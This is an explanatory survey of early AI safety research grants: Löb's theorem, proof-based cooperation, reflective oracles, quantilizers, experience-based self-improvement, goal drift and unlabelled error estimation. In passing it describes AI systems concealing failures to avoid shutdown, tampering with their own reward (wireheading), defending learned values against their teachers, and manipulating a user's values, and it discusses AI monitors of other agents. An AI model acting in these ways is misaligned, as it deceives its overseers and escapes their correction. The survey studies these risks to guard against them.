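Löb's theorem states that a system of axioms, even a sound one, can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" (written □p → p) only if it can also prove p. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrated this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers. If the hypothesis is false, axioms that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, it is true" could also prove the false hypothesis itself.

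The argument for the theorem assumes that the system proves □p → p, and has five steps:

1. A standard construction provides a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then p is true".
2. Suppose ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that ψ has one. Combining the two gives a proof of p. So if ψ has a proof, p has a proof.
3. By assumption, if p has a proof, p is true. So if ψ has a proof, p is true.
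4. The conclusion of step 3 is equivalent to ψ, so the system has now proved ψ.
5. Since ψ has a proof, step 3 gives p.

Now suppose an agent is deciding whether to switch on a more capable successor, which uses the same axioms and also acts only on proofs of safety. The agent cannot predict everything the successor will do, so it would like to reason that the successor will take only actions with a proof of safety, and that any action with such a proof is safe. But the second claim is □p → p, where p is "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this claim only for actions it can already prove safe. If it adopted the claim as an axiom for every action, the new system would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones.

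One partial solution is for each agent to approve only successors with weaker axioms. If each level of axioms adds the assumption that the level below is reliable, an agent at level 3 can approve a successor at level 2, and so on down to level 0, where an agent cannot approve any successor. This is awkward because successors are supposed to become more capable, but each one has to be able to prove less than the agent before it.

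By 2015 several partial solutions existed, but only as proofs on paper. Kumar explained in his summary on the Future of Life Institute page that they were not easy to implement because existing software had too little support for self-referential reasoning. He proposed to build toy agents that used these solutions, partly to interest developers of proof assistants, which are programs that help users construct formal proofs and check every step.

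Kumar and Fallenstein had already taken a first step in a 2015 paper, where they implemented a limited version of "if it has a proof, it is true" in a proof assistant called HOL4. To avoid Löb's theorem, they assumed that a very large infinite set exists, which made the system strong enough to justify trusting the version of itself without that assumption. An infinite series of such assumptions extended the method to agents that replace themselves repeatedly. The paper appeared at about the time the grants began, so it is better seen as the basis of Kumar's project than as its product. FLI's web page lists no publication from the project, although Kumar and Fallenstein attended a MIRI workshop on self-reference and formal verification in April 2016.

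### Cooperation through proofs

Critch found a use for the same theorem. He acknowledged the FLI grant in his paper and said that Paul Christiano's belief that some such result should exist strongly influenced his decision to look for it.

The setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player earns 1 point more by defecting, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

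In Critch's version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. Moshe Tennenholtz had earlier proposed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This makes cooperation stable, but adding one comment to either program's code is enough to end it, and two such programs written in different languages would defect against each other.

Critch's main example, FairBot, searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other when k is large enough, but this is hard to guess. Each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch reported that he had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one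 either predicted defection or reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

For large k, the two FairBots cooperate. Let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If p has a short enough proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so p will be true. This implication, □p → p, can be proved from the program's code, so p itself has a proof by Löb's theorem. Each program finds that proof and cooperates.

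The ordinary theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so it could not apply to programs that have to stop searching. Critch proved a version for limited lengths:

If the system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Here □_f(k) means "has a proof of at most f(k) characters". The limit f(k) must grow fast enough to leave room for the argument itself. If proofs about proofs are written efficiently, any f(k) that grows faster than log k is enough, because writing down the number k takes about log k characters.

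The cooperation result also applies to programs other than FairBot. Any two programs, even quite different ones, will cooperate if each is bound to do so whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if their search limits are large enough. FairBot also cannot be exploited, because it defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and no such proof exists for an opponent that will defect (as long as the axioms are sound). Other programs that meet the condition for cooperation may be exploitable, since a program that always cooperates also meets it.

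Critch argued that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. This was a reply to the objection that FairBot should print "defect" at the last moment, when its opponent has already decided. A program that would do this has different code, and its opponent would have read that code.

"Bounded" in this theorem refers to the length of the proofs, not the time needed to find them. There are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 binary characters, so a program that tried every possible proof of that length would never finish. A real system would need to search directly for the relevant argument, as a mathematician does, and its opponent's code would need to be simple enough to reason about.

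*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes the opposite approach to Critch's by developing logics in which Löb's theorem does not hold, so that an agent can trust its own reasoning. The paper presents these logics as a complement to his work and does not settle whether agents using them would cooperate or defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Agents that predict each other

Most agents cannot read each other's code, so they have to learn about each other by watching. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of policies that the other agent might be following, gives each a positive probability, and updates those probabilities as it sees what the other does. If the other's real policy is on the list, the agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", and it can learn to predict the other reliably.

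But the other agent is doing the same thing, so its policy is the best response to its own list of policies. That response is usually more complicated than anything on the list. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

Small sets of policies that solve the grain of truth problem were already known. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Every policy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever an agent believes about which of these policies it faces, its best response is also in the set. But if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, the best response can fall outside the set.

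Their general solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). It answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may also consult the oracle. Programs can use the oracle instead of simulating each other, which would never end.

The definition avoids a paradox about self-reference by letting the oracle answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. Suppose T asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, since T would always output 0 if the oracle always answered yes, and always output 1 if it always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, T outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the definition allows a random answer.

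Leike and colleagues considered every environment that a program with access to such an oracle can compute. A Bayesian agent that assigns some probability to each of these environments can compute its best policy using the same oracle. Any environment containing that agent is therefore also in the set, so equally powerful agents can each include the other in the environments they consider possible.

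No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but an algorithm can approximate one by producing a series of answers that get closer to correct ones. A user who stops the algorithm can never be sure how close it has come. In this respect the result is slightly less practical than logical induction, where a program can compute the probabilities for any given day exactly.

If all the agents know the game, a grain of truth is enough for them to reach an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain much by changing its policy. If they have to learn the game as well, Bayesian agents can fail to reach one. Leike and colleagues give the example of two agents who repeatedly choose heads or tails, where the first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. Either could win every round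 by changing its policy. But if both begin with a strong belief that any change will lead to zero reward forever, neither tries one, so neither finds out that the belief is false.

With Thompson sampling, an agent explores enough to correct a bad starting belief. From time to time it picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Leike and colleagues proved that when all agents learn this way, they converge to an approximate equilibrium in any computable environment.

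Of MIRI's results from this period, the work on reflective oracles has the clearest recent line of technical development. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to games with many successive moves, again using Thompson sampling. It also answers a question from 2023 by constructing an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy.

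### Quantilizers

An agent that searches hard for the highest-scoring action will tend to find actions where the score is wrong, as the *Road Runner* agent did when it found a gap in its Blocker. Taylor's quantilizers address this danger by searching less hard, by an amount that the designer chooses.

The designer of a quantilizer gives it a baseline distribution γ over actions, a utility function U and a fraction q. The baseline might describe what a competent employee would do. The quantilizer ranks the actions by U, keeps the best ones until they make up a share q of the baseline probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to γ. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1 percent of what the employee would do, as ranked by U.

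The safety guarantee takes one line to prove. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline, so for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. With q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times that of the baseline. The designer does not need to know what the cost is, which is the main attraction, since costs that designers can write down can go into U.

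Suppose one in a million of the employee's possible business plans involves a fraud that U fails to penalise. In the worst case, all the fraudulent plans are in the top 1 percent, and the quantilizer chooses one with probability 1 in 10,000. A maximiser would be certain to choose one if the highest-scoring plan were fraudulent.

The loss in performance depends on how the scores are distributed. If plans are evenly spread between 0 and 100 points, the baseline averages 50, the top 1 percent averages 99.5, and a maximiser gets 100. Giving up the last half point seems well worth it. But if almost all the value lies in one plan in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will almost never find it.

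The guarantee has two other limits. It depends on how safe the baseline is. If one plan in 50 is disastrous, a factor of 100 allows the quantilizer to choose a disaster every time. The guarantee also weakens when the agent makes a series of separate choices and the harm comes from their combination. Three choices with q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence up to a million (100³) times as likely as under the baseline. The designer can avoid this by applying the method once to whole plans, but then the agent must commit to a complete plan in advance.

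Developers of language models use a mathematically similar method called best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to the same question and a scoring program picks the best. The chance of a harmful final answer is at most n times the chance that a single answer is harmful, so 100 samples give the same bound as q = 0.01. Picking the best of several attempts is an obvious idea, so its use is not evidence of Taylor's influence. Her analysis does explain why moderate selection of this kind is safer than unlimited optimization against the same score, provided that the original model is fairly safe.

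### The dispute over relevance, and MIRI's change of direction

The main dispute about this research is whether theorems about ideal reasoners are relevant to the systems that companies build. Critch argued that some future systems may well be able to reason about their own design and that of others. He pointed out that people can already give a theorem prover its own source code and ask for proofs about it. He compared his approach to that of Thomas Schelling, who began his work on nuclear deterrence by analysing very simple games.

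Modern language models are neural networks with billions of parameters. They do not act on proofs, and nobody can prove much of interest about how one will treat an opponent. Developers decide whether to release a new model mainly by testing it, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for them. Even in 2015, another grantee, the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, rejected proofs as a basis for safe self-improvement and proposed relying on experience instead.

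In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked technical reviewers to assess several of MIRI's earlier papers, and concluded that MIRI's research agenda had made limited progress and was less promising than other safety research. But in 2017 it gave MIRI a much larger grant, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed the logical induction paper very favourably. The review is good evidence of the paper's quality, but it does not show whether the result will ever help make a real system safe.

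The grant may have achieved at least as much by bringing researchers together as by producing theorems. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran a 22-day colloquium series in Berkeley in mid-2016, which drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions. Its four workshops covered transparency, robustness, the specification of preferences, and situations with several agents, a much wider range than MIRI's own research. Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman, who all had FLI grants, took part. The workshop on preferences included Owain Evans, Stuart Armstrong, Ryan Carey, David Krueger and Jan Leike. A year later Leike was one of the lead researchers on the paper on training agents from human comparisons of video clips. It is unclear how much the meetings influenced any of this, since most of these people already worked on related problems.

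In 2018 MIRI announced that it had started a new line of research the year before and would keep most of its new results private by default. At the end of 2020 it reported that this programme had largely failed. It was referring to the newer work, not the papers from the grant, but it did not conclude that the older approach would succeed instead. In early 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now argues for an international halt to the development of AI systems more capable than people.

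## Self-improving and brain-like systems

Some grantees wanted self-improving machines that did not rely on proofs. Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, received $196,650 to develop an approach based on experience. Four smaller grants also concerned how advanced systems might develop. Seth Herd received $98,400 to study machines with brain-like motives, Adrian Weller $50,000 for AI agents that police other agents, Bart Selman $24,950 to study how fast AI could progress beyond human level, and Kaj Sotala $20,000 for research on human-like concepts. The Future of Life Institute's two publication lists include nothing by these four, though Herd and Sotala did publish relevant work.

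### Self-modification tested by experience

An agent that makes better and better changes to its own code is engaged in recursive self-improvement, as Davey (2016) explains in *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* The danger is that one of the changes removes a constraint that the designers built in. Steunebrink's proposal, reproduced by Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, gave three arguments against using proofs to prevent this:

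- A proof depends on a simplified description of the world and of the constraints, and the description may be wrong.
- Agents that insist on proofs run into Löb's theorem, so they gradually lose trust in their future selves.
- Someone has to find a useful change that is also provably safe, which takes either enormous foresight or an impossibly long search.

The project's main paper, *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016) by Steunebrink and colleagues, develops the last argument. Earlier researchers typically started with an agent and a proposed change, and asked whether the agent could prove the change safe. They did not address where the proposal comes from or how to build a machine that can judge it.

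Steunebrink's alternative was "experience-based AI", or EXPAI. An EXPAI system makes very small, reversible additions to its code. It tries each addition without first reasoning about whether it is safe, rates the results over time, and either relies on the addition more or drops it.

For example, suppose a hospital delivery robot adds a rule to slow down near the kitchen, where people often step out with trolleys. At first it follows the rule on one trip in ten. If those trips have fewer near-collisions and few late deliveries, it follows the rule more often. If they don't, it deletes the rule. Because a bad change does little harm, the robot can try many changes, which makes good ones much easier to find.

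The main weakness is that experience provides little evidence about situations the machine has not met. Even in familiar situations, rare failures are hard to find. If a new rule causes an accident once in 10,000 uses, it has a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 trials without one. The robot would need about 30,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing an accident. If the rule fails only on wet floors, no number of trials on dry floors will reveal the problem.

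Small, reversible steps do not fully solve this, because deleting the rule after an accident does not undo the accident. Small losses can also add up. If a test allows each change to reduce some safety margin by 1 percent, 100 changes could leave only 37 percent of it. Systems able to plan may also have a reason to conceal failures that would get them shut down, according to the Future of Life Institute's description of a 2016 workshop that Steunebrink attended.

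Unlike testing, a valid proof guarantees its result in every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. Steunebrink could rightly reply that a proof is no better than testing when the world differs from those assumptions. The two methods seem complementary, since tests can check the assumptions a proof depends on.

His own answer to the problem was education. The machine would start from a small "seed" of code and learn from teachers in a controlled setting, where its mistakes would do little harm. The teachers would also test whether it kept to its constraints under pressure. They might give the delivery robot an urgent job when the only fast route goes through a ward it must not enter. If it failed, they would teach it again or redesign it. In a 2017 talk, Steunebrink (*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*) said that the people who teach the system have more influence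 over whether it becomes benevolent than the people who build the initial version.

Teachers would need some way to compare the difficulty of tasks, and to tell whether a machine has understood a lesson or only memorised the answers. Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues discuss these subjects in two companion papers, *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* and *About Understanding*. All three papers appeared in the proceedings of the 2016 *Artificial General Intelligence* conference, edited by Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel (2016).

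IDSIA had promised a "widely applicable" method for controlling the growth of such systems. In October 2016 the teaching method was still under development, and judging by their titles, none of the project's listed papers presents the finished method. Kumar also mentions unpublished requirements for teaching a machine ethical values. One was that the machine's values should become constraints that it feels compelled to protect against interference. If the teaching went wrong, the machine might protect the wrong values against its own teachers.

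Much of the approach also predates the grant. In a 2013 report with the same title as Steunebrink's talk, Nivel, Thórisson, Steunebrink and 10 colleagues described a machine that starts from a small seed and improves as it works by building models of itself and its surroundings. The grant seems to have shifted Steunebrink's attention from building such a machine to teaching it safely.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

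Some later systems also change their own code and keep the changes that work. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, from 2023, starts with a short program that improves other programs by prompting a language model for several new versions, scoring them and returning the best. The researchers then ran this program on itself. On a small set of tasks, the rewritten version produced significantly better programs than the original.

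STOP suggests that a language model can write the proposals, which is a practical answer to the question in "Growing Recursive Self-Improvers" about where they come from. But STOP immediately picks the version with the highest score, whereas an EXPAI system would introduce a change slowly and keep rating it. The language model also stays the same, so the STOP paper does not consider this full recursive self-improvement.

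By 2026 there were many more kinds of self-improving systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes systems that revise their answers, adapt the software around them while in use, train on data they generated, and increasingly do AI research. Steunebrink was right that machines could improve themselves without proving each change safe.

None of this shows that the newer systems build on Steunebrink's work. Trying variations and keeping the best is a much older idea in computing. The strategies the language model generated for improving the program in STOP included genetic algorithms, a decades-old method of this kind. No system is known to have adopted Steunebrink's rules for phasing in changes or his teaching method, either of which would be clear evidence that it built on his work.

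Deep learning probably limited the use of his ideas. A neural network stores what it has learned across millions or billions of numbers, and training adjusts many of them at once. Engineers can restore an earlier copy of the whole network, but they usually cannot remove one learned rule without affecting the rest. Ordinary code is easier to change piece by piece, which may be why the software around language models resembles EXPAI most closely. Another obstacle, which Kumar mentions, is that people would have to spend a lot of time teaching each machine in person.

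### How a machine's goals can drift

Small changes can also accumulate in a machine's goals as it learns, even if no one rewrites its code. Herd, a neuroscientist at the University of Colorado, proposed to study this with a neural network model of how people make decisions. He planned to place the model in a very simple environment and watch how its behaviour changed as it learned.

After the first year, Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Seth Herd* that Herd and his colleague David Jilk had worked on the theory, but the computational work was still to come. The model was under development for a separate project on the neural basis of human decisions. It is unclear whether the planned simulations took place.

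The theory appears in a 2018 book chapter, *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues. The chapter has no acknowledgements, so it is best classed as follow-on work, although it covers the subject of the grant closely. It distinguishes two kinds of drift:

- *Motivation drift* is a change in what an agent wants, as when someone learns to like mushrooms.
- *Representation drift* is a change in how the agent understands the world, which changes what its goals mean in practice. Someone who cares about pets might decide that cows are pets too, and start protecting them.

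Motivation drift happens in people because things that predict a reward, such as money, become rewarding in themselves. Suppose a care robot earns reward when its owner is healthy, and learns that an empty pill box predicts good health. If it learns as people do, it may start to value empty pill boxes, and eventually throw the pills away to empty the box.

The obvious remedy, permanently fixing the goal as "keep the owner healthy" and having the robot predict the effect on health every time, makes representation drift more dangerous. The goal stays the same, but the robot's understanding of it can change as it learns more medicine. It may conclude, for example, that a sedated owner under constant observation is healthier than one who goes out.

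In humans, the process that causes motivation drift can limit the damage from representation drift. The chapter gives the example of a Christian who loses her faith but still believes in helping the poor. She may first have valued this as a way to obey God but later came to value it for its own sake, so the value survives the loss of the original reason.

Herd and colleagues also considered *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own reward system or its picture of the world. Suppose the care robot earns 10 points a day for good care, and could edit its code to receive 1,000 a day for nothing. It will make the edit if it maximises future points, but not if it judges each possible future by its present goal, because nobody would be looking after the owner. An agent could also deceive itself, for example by simulating happy rabbits when its goal is to look after real ones.

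| Risk | Goals that spread by association, as in people | Fixed goals written by designers |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Present | Eliminated |
| Representation drift | Much reduced | Possibly catastrophic |
| Wireheading | Present | Reduced |

Another drawback of fixed goals is that judging every action by its predicted effect on the world takes far more computation than relying on learned associations. An agent with 5 options at each of 10 steps has almost 10 million sequences to consider. Herd and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the agent uses quick associations to decide what to think about and full predictions to decide what to do.

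The chapter leans towards the human-like design, partly on the grounds that most people are arguably kind enough to use great power well. This is the weakest step in its argument. Herd, who later wrote about alignment on online forums, gave up the related view that we can adequately reason about such machines as if they were people. He thought engineers would probably fail to reproduce human social instincts, and that even people behave well largely because of the societies around them.

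The analysis remains useful as a list of ways to fail, though it concludes that none of it is certain. Drift has become a more practical concern now that some systems adapt during use or train on their own output. Research on brain-like motives also continues. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, which introduces a series of online posts, traces all human desires directly or indirectly to innate rewards such as eating when hungry. Its subject is very close to Herd's, but both draw on the same neuroscience, so the similarity is weak evidence that Herd's work influenced it.

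### Values as learned concepts

Sotala treated the process that Herd called motivation drift as the source of human values. He proposed a literature review and experiments in which neural networks would learn moral concepts. This continued work he had begun before the grant. In an earlier paper, announced by MIRI, he had suggested that the brain forms concepts by a fairly small set of rules, which a machine might be able to copy.

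The grant's one traceable product is a theoretical paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), which acknowledges the grant by number. It argues that an AI system needs to know more about people than which options they choose. In one test, three-year-olds point at either a tray with two treats or a tray with five, and receive the treats on the other tray. They often point at the five treats, and so get two, even though they understand the rule. An observer who looked only at the outcomes would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

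Choices also give little guidance when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above his land without limit. Aeroplanes made that rule absurd, and the US Supreme Court upheld a narrower one in 1946. A machine could not have worked out how to revise the old rule from the fact that people accepted it, without also having information about why they cared about owning land.

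Sotala's definition draws on the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, which an agent receives now, and value, the reward it can expect from a situation later. He proposed that human values are concepts that group situations in which people have received rewards, and that people come to care about these concepts for their own sake. Feelings reflect how valuable each concept is. After an assault, for example, a person may fear the street where it happened.

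As partial support, Sotala cited a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. Its neural network formed similar internal representations of screens with similar expected scores, even when the screens looked different. This shows that a learning system can organise its inputs by value, but not that people's moral concepts develop in the same way.

A machine could use the theory by learning what a person finds rewarding, mapping the concepts she has attached feelings to, and predicting how she would judge a new situation. It would also check whether she would approve of its actions, which should stop it from rewiring her brain to make her easy to please. Sotala allowed that the machine might nudge her towards values that are easier to satisfy, if her present values endorsed this. That exception creates a risk of manipulation, since a persuasive machine might be able to get her to endorse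 the change.

Sotala acknowledged that the theory was not specific enough to make new predictions and did not fully explain why people act against their higher wishes, as addicts do. The paper contains no experiments, and Kumar's 2016 profile, *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, lists no results. The budget is a better explanation for the lack of results than the turn to deep learning. It would have paid for less than four months of a graduate student's time, based on Open Philanthropy's estimate of what a student costs. The turn to deep learning cannot explain the lack of results, because Sotala had planned to use deep learning.

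The general idea reappeared in a 2023 workshop paper, *Concept Alignment*, in which Rane, Bruna and colleagues argued that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. Tom Griffiths, a co-author, taught the course on human-compatible AI with Russell, so the paper has a personal link to the grant round through a different project. There is no evidence that it draws on Sotala's project.

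### Limits on progress, and agents that police agents

Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, asked whether AI would progress even faster once it reached human level. He planned to use complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

The benefit of extra computing power depends heavily on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a machine becomes 100 times faster. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, the machine can handle problems 10 times as large. If the work doubles with each added item, it can handle only six or seven more items. A self-improving system might therefore improve quickly at some kinds of thinking and barely improve at others.

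This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence would grow without limit in every direction, but it is weaker evidence about how far AI could surpass people. Complexity theory often describes the hardest cases, and many real problems are easier. Approximate answers are also often good enough, and people cannot solve the hardest cases either.

Weller, at Cambridge, proposed a one-year study of AI agents that watch other agents and report unusual or harmful behaviour. The watching agents might also set traps for agents that misbehave, and he planned to consider whether they should be allowed to intervene. He also wanted to study simple models of evolving agents to look for general lessons.

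When harmful actions are rare, most of the police agent's alarms may be false. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are harmful, and the agent catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8 percent of its alarms will be correct. If it can punish or disable other agents, most of those it acts against will have done nothing wrong. A second police agent helps only if it makes different mistakes, and two agents with the same training may well make the same ones.

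Developers now often use one AI model to monitor another, which is close to Weller's first theme, but monitoring is a natural idea and nothing connects the current practice to his project.

The Future of Life Institute's web page lists no papers by Selman or Weller, but it does list several meetings they took part in. Selman helped design a Hastings Center workshop on autonomous systems and attended MIRI's workshop on robustness. Weller co-organised the 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning that Open Philanthropy considered useful. Their grants may have contributed more through these meetings than through research, though both men were established enough that they might have taken part without them.

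Selman's budget would have paid for less than five months of a graduate student's time, and Weller's for less than ten. With so little money, the lack of a visible line of research is not surprising, and it is weak evidence about whether the questions were good. Steunebrink's award was well above the round's median, so budget size is a much weaker explanation for the limited use of his work.

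## Detecting when a learned model will fail

Like Steunebrink's self-improving machines, ordinary machine learning models can fail in unfamiliar situations, and they usually give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar. Five grants funded work on this problem. Percy Liang at Stanford received $255,160, Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University $200,000, Brian Ziebart at the University of Illinois at Chicago $134,247, Fuxin Li at Oregon State $121,642, and Benjamin Rubinstein at the University of Melbourne $98,532.

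In his project summary, which appears in *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016), Liang argued that safe AI needs realistic and testable assumptions. This is a useful standard for all five projects, because most of their methods offer guarantees that hold only under certain assumptions.

### Estimating errors without labels

Developers normally measure a model's error by comparing its answers with the correct labels, but those labels are usually unavailable once the model is in use. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, a listed output of Liang's grant, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) showed how to estimate the error without labels, even on data very different from the training data.

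The method needs three *views* of each input that are independent given the true label. For example, a car might detect pedestrians with a camera, a radar and a heat sensor. When a pedestrian is present, whether the camera misses her must not change the chance that the radar does too.

Suppose the three sensors are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, whether or not anyone is there, but the developers don't know these figures. Two sensors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the camera and radar agree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the time. Let c be twice a sensor's accuracy minus 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect sensor. If two sensors agree at rate g, then 2g − 1 = c₁c₂.

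| Pair | Agreement rate g | 2g − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | 74% | 0.48 |
| Camera and heat sensor | 66% | 0.32 |
| Radar and heat sensor | 62% | 0.24 |

For the camera, c² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c = 0.8 and the accuracy is 90 percent, calculated without labels. Two sensors would not be enough, because a product of 0.48 could come from accuracies of 90 and 80 percent or of 98 and 75 percent.

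Steinhardt and Liang's version handles any number of classes, and sensors that give each class a score instead of a simple answer. If h₁ and h₂ are the lists of scores from two views, then

E[h₁h₂ᵀ] = M₁ diag(π) M₂ᵀ

Each entry of the matrix M₁ is the average score that the first view gives one class when a given class is correct, and π contains the share of each class. The left-hand side can be computed without labels. The program combines this equation with a similar one for all three views to solve for the matrices and work out the error. The number of examples required does not depend on the size of the model, but in practice it grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes.

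Earlier methods of this kind mostly counted answers as right or wrong. This one also works with the *log loss*, a common training measure equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Developers can therefore use the estimate to improve a model on unlabelled data.

In the example, c = −0.8 also solves c² = 0.64, so the agreement rates are also consistent with a camera that is wrong 90 percent of the time. The method therefore has to assume that the model is still right more often than it would be with the labels swapped. The camera's accuracy would be impossible to calculate if the heat sensor guessed at random, because two of the products would be zero.

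Shared mistakes are a more serious problem in practice. Suppose all three sensors are 95 percent accurate in clear weather, with independent errors. In fog, which lasts 30 percent of the time, they all make the same guess and are right half the time. Each sensor's true accuracy is about 82 percent. But any two of them agree 93 percent of the time, and the method treats that agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it estimates that each sensor is about 97 percent accurate.

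The team tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, but changed the images to satisfy the assumption that the data come in three independent views. Each test image combined pixels from three randomly chosen pictures of the same digit, with every third pixel coming from the same picture. The method still estimated the error accurately as the researchers altered the brightness of the test images by increasing amounts. A model retrained using the method did worse than the original after a small change in brightness but much better after a large one. These results are good evidence that the mathematics works, but the experiment did not test whether real data satisfy the assumption.

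Steinhardt and Liang called this assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They showed how to relax it when the dependence comes from known kinds of subclass, such as different ways of writing a 4. They left open how much other dependence the method could tolerate.

### Answering only when the data settle the matter

Another listed paper from Liang's group takes the opposite approach and refuses to answer when the training data leave any doubt. Khani and colleagues (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, considered every rule that fits the training examples:

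C = {M : M(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example i}

The program answers a new question x only if all the rules in C give the same answer. Otherwise it returns "don't know".

For example, suppose a program learns a café's prices from two bills. A coffee and a tea cost $5, and a coffee, a tea and a cake cost $9. In every price list that fits these bills, the cake costs $4 and two coffees with two teas cost $10, so the program can give both prices. It cannot give the price of a coffee alone, because the bills fit both a $3 coffee with a $2 tea and a $1 coffee with a $4 tea.

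If the true rule is in the set of candidates, the program never gives a wrong answer. It also answers as many questions as it can without risking a wrong answer, since any further answer would contradict at least one rule that might be true. Khani and colleagues applied this method to translating sentences into formal representations of their meaning.

The guarantee no longer holds if the café gives a discount to anyone who buys coffee and cake together, because then no simple price list is correct. A single mistake on a bill could also make the program present a wrong price as certain. Modern neural networks are so flexible that different networks can fit the same training data and still give different answers to almost any new question, so a system that answered only when all of them agreed would answer very few questions.

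The first topic in MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda, Taylor (2016), is a closely related problem called "inductive ambiguity identification", which means noticing when the training data are compatible with several answers. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, based on a talk about the agenda, connects the problem with an older framework called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". The resemblance between the two groups' problems does not show that either group influenced the other.

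### Unfamiliar kinds of object

A model can also withhold an answer because an input looks unlike anything in its training data. The distinction behind Dietterich's project, which he explained in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is between "known unknowns", uncertainties that a system can reason about explicitly, such as whether a pedestrian will cross the road, and "unknown unknowns", things its models leave out altogether.

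Most image classifiers choose from a fixed list of categories. If a car's classifier has a thousand categories and the car encounters a new kind of object, the classifier has to assign it to one of the thousand. Dietterich called this the open category problem.

His team first tested *conformal prediction*, a method that returns a set of possible labels and includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. According to *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), it worked very well when every test image belonged to a familiar category but failed badly on new categories. As a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) was trained on more data from the familiar categories, it became very confident that the new objects belonged to them. A neural network trained on ordinary photographs made a similar mistake with icons from the computer game *Nethack*.

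The team also compared methods that score how unusual each input is. The *isolation forest* did best. It cuts the data at random points and counts how many cuts it takes to separate an input from the rest. Suppose a shop's customers are aged 20 to 30, apart from one who is 90. The first random cut between 20 and 90 separates the oldest customer with probability 60/70, or 86 percent. Separating a customer aged 25 takes at least two cuts, one on each side. The forest averages the count over many sets of random cuts.

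Each set of cuts divides the data into patterns, such as "older than 60", and an anomaly is an input that fits a rare one. A listed paper by Siddiqui and colleagues studied how many examples this kind of *rare-pattern anomaly detection* needs. A standard bound gives the main idea. To estimate the frequencies of H patterns to within ε, with at most a probability δ that any estimate is further off, it is enough to have

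n = ln(2H/δ) / (2ε²)

examples. With ε and δ both at 0.05, 1,000 patterns require about 2,100 examples and a million patterns only about 3,500. Precision is much more expensive. Estimating the frequencies to within half a percentage point instead of five would take 100 times as many examples under this bound.

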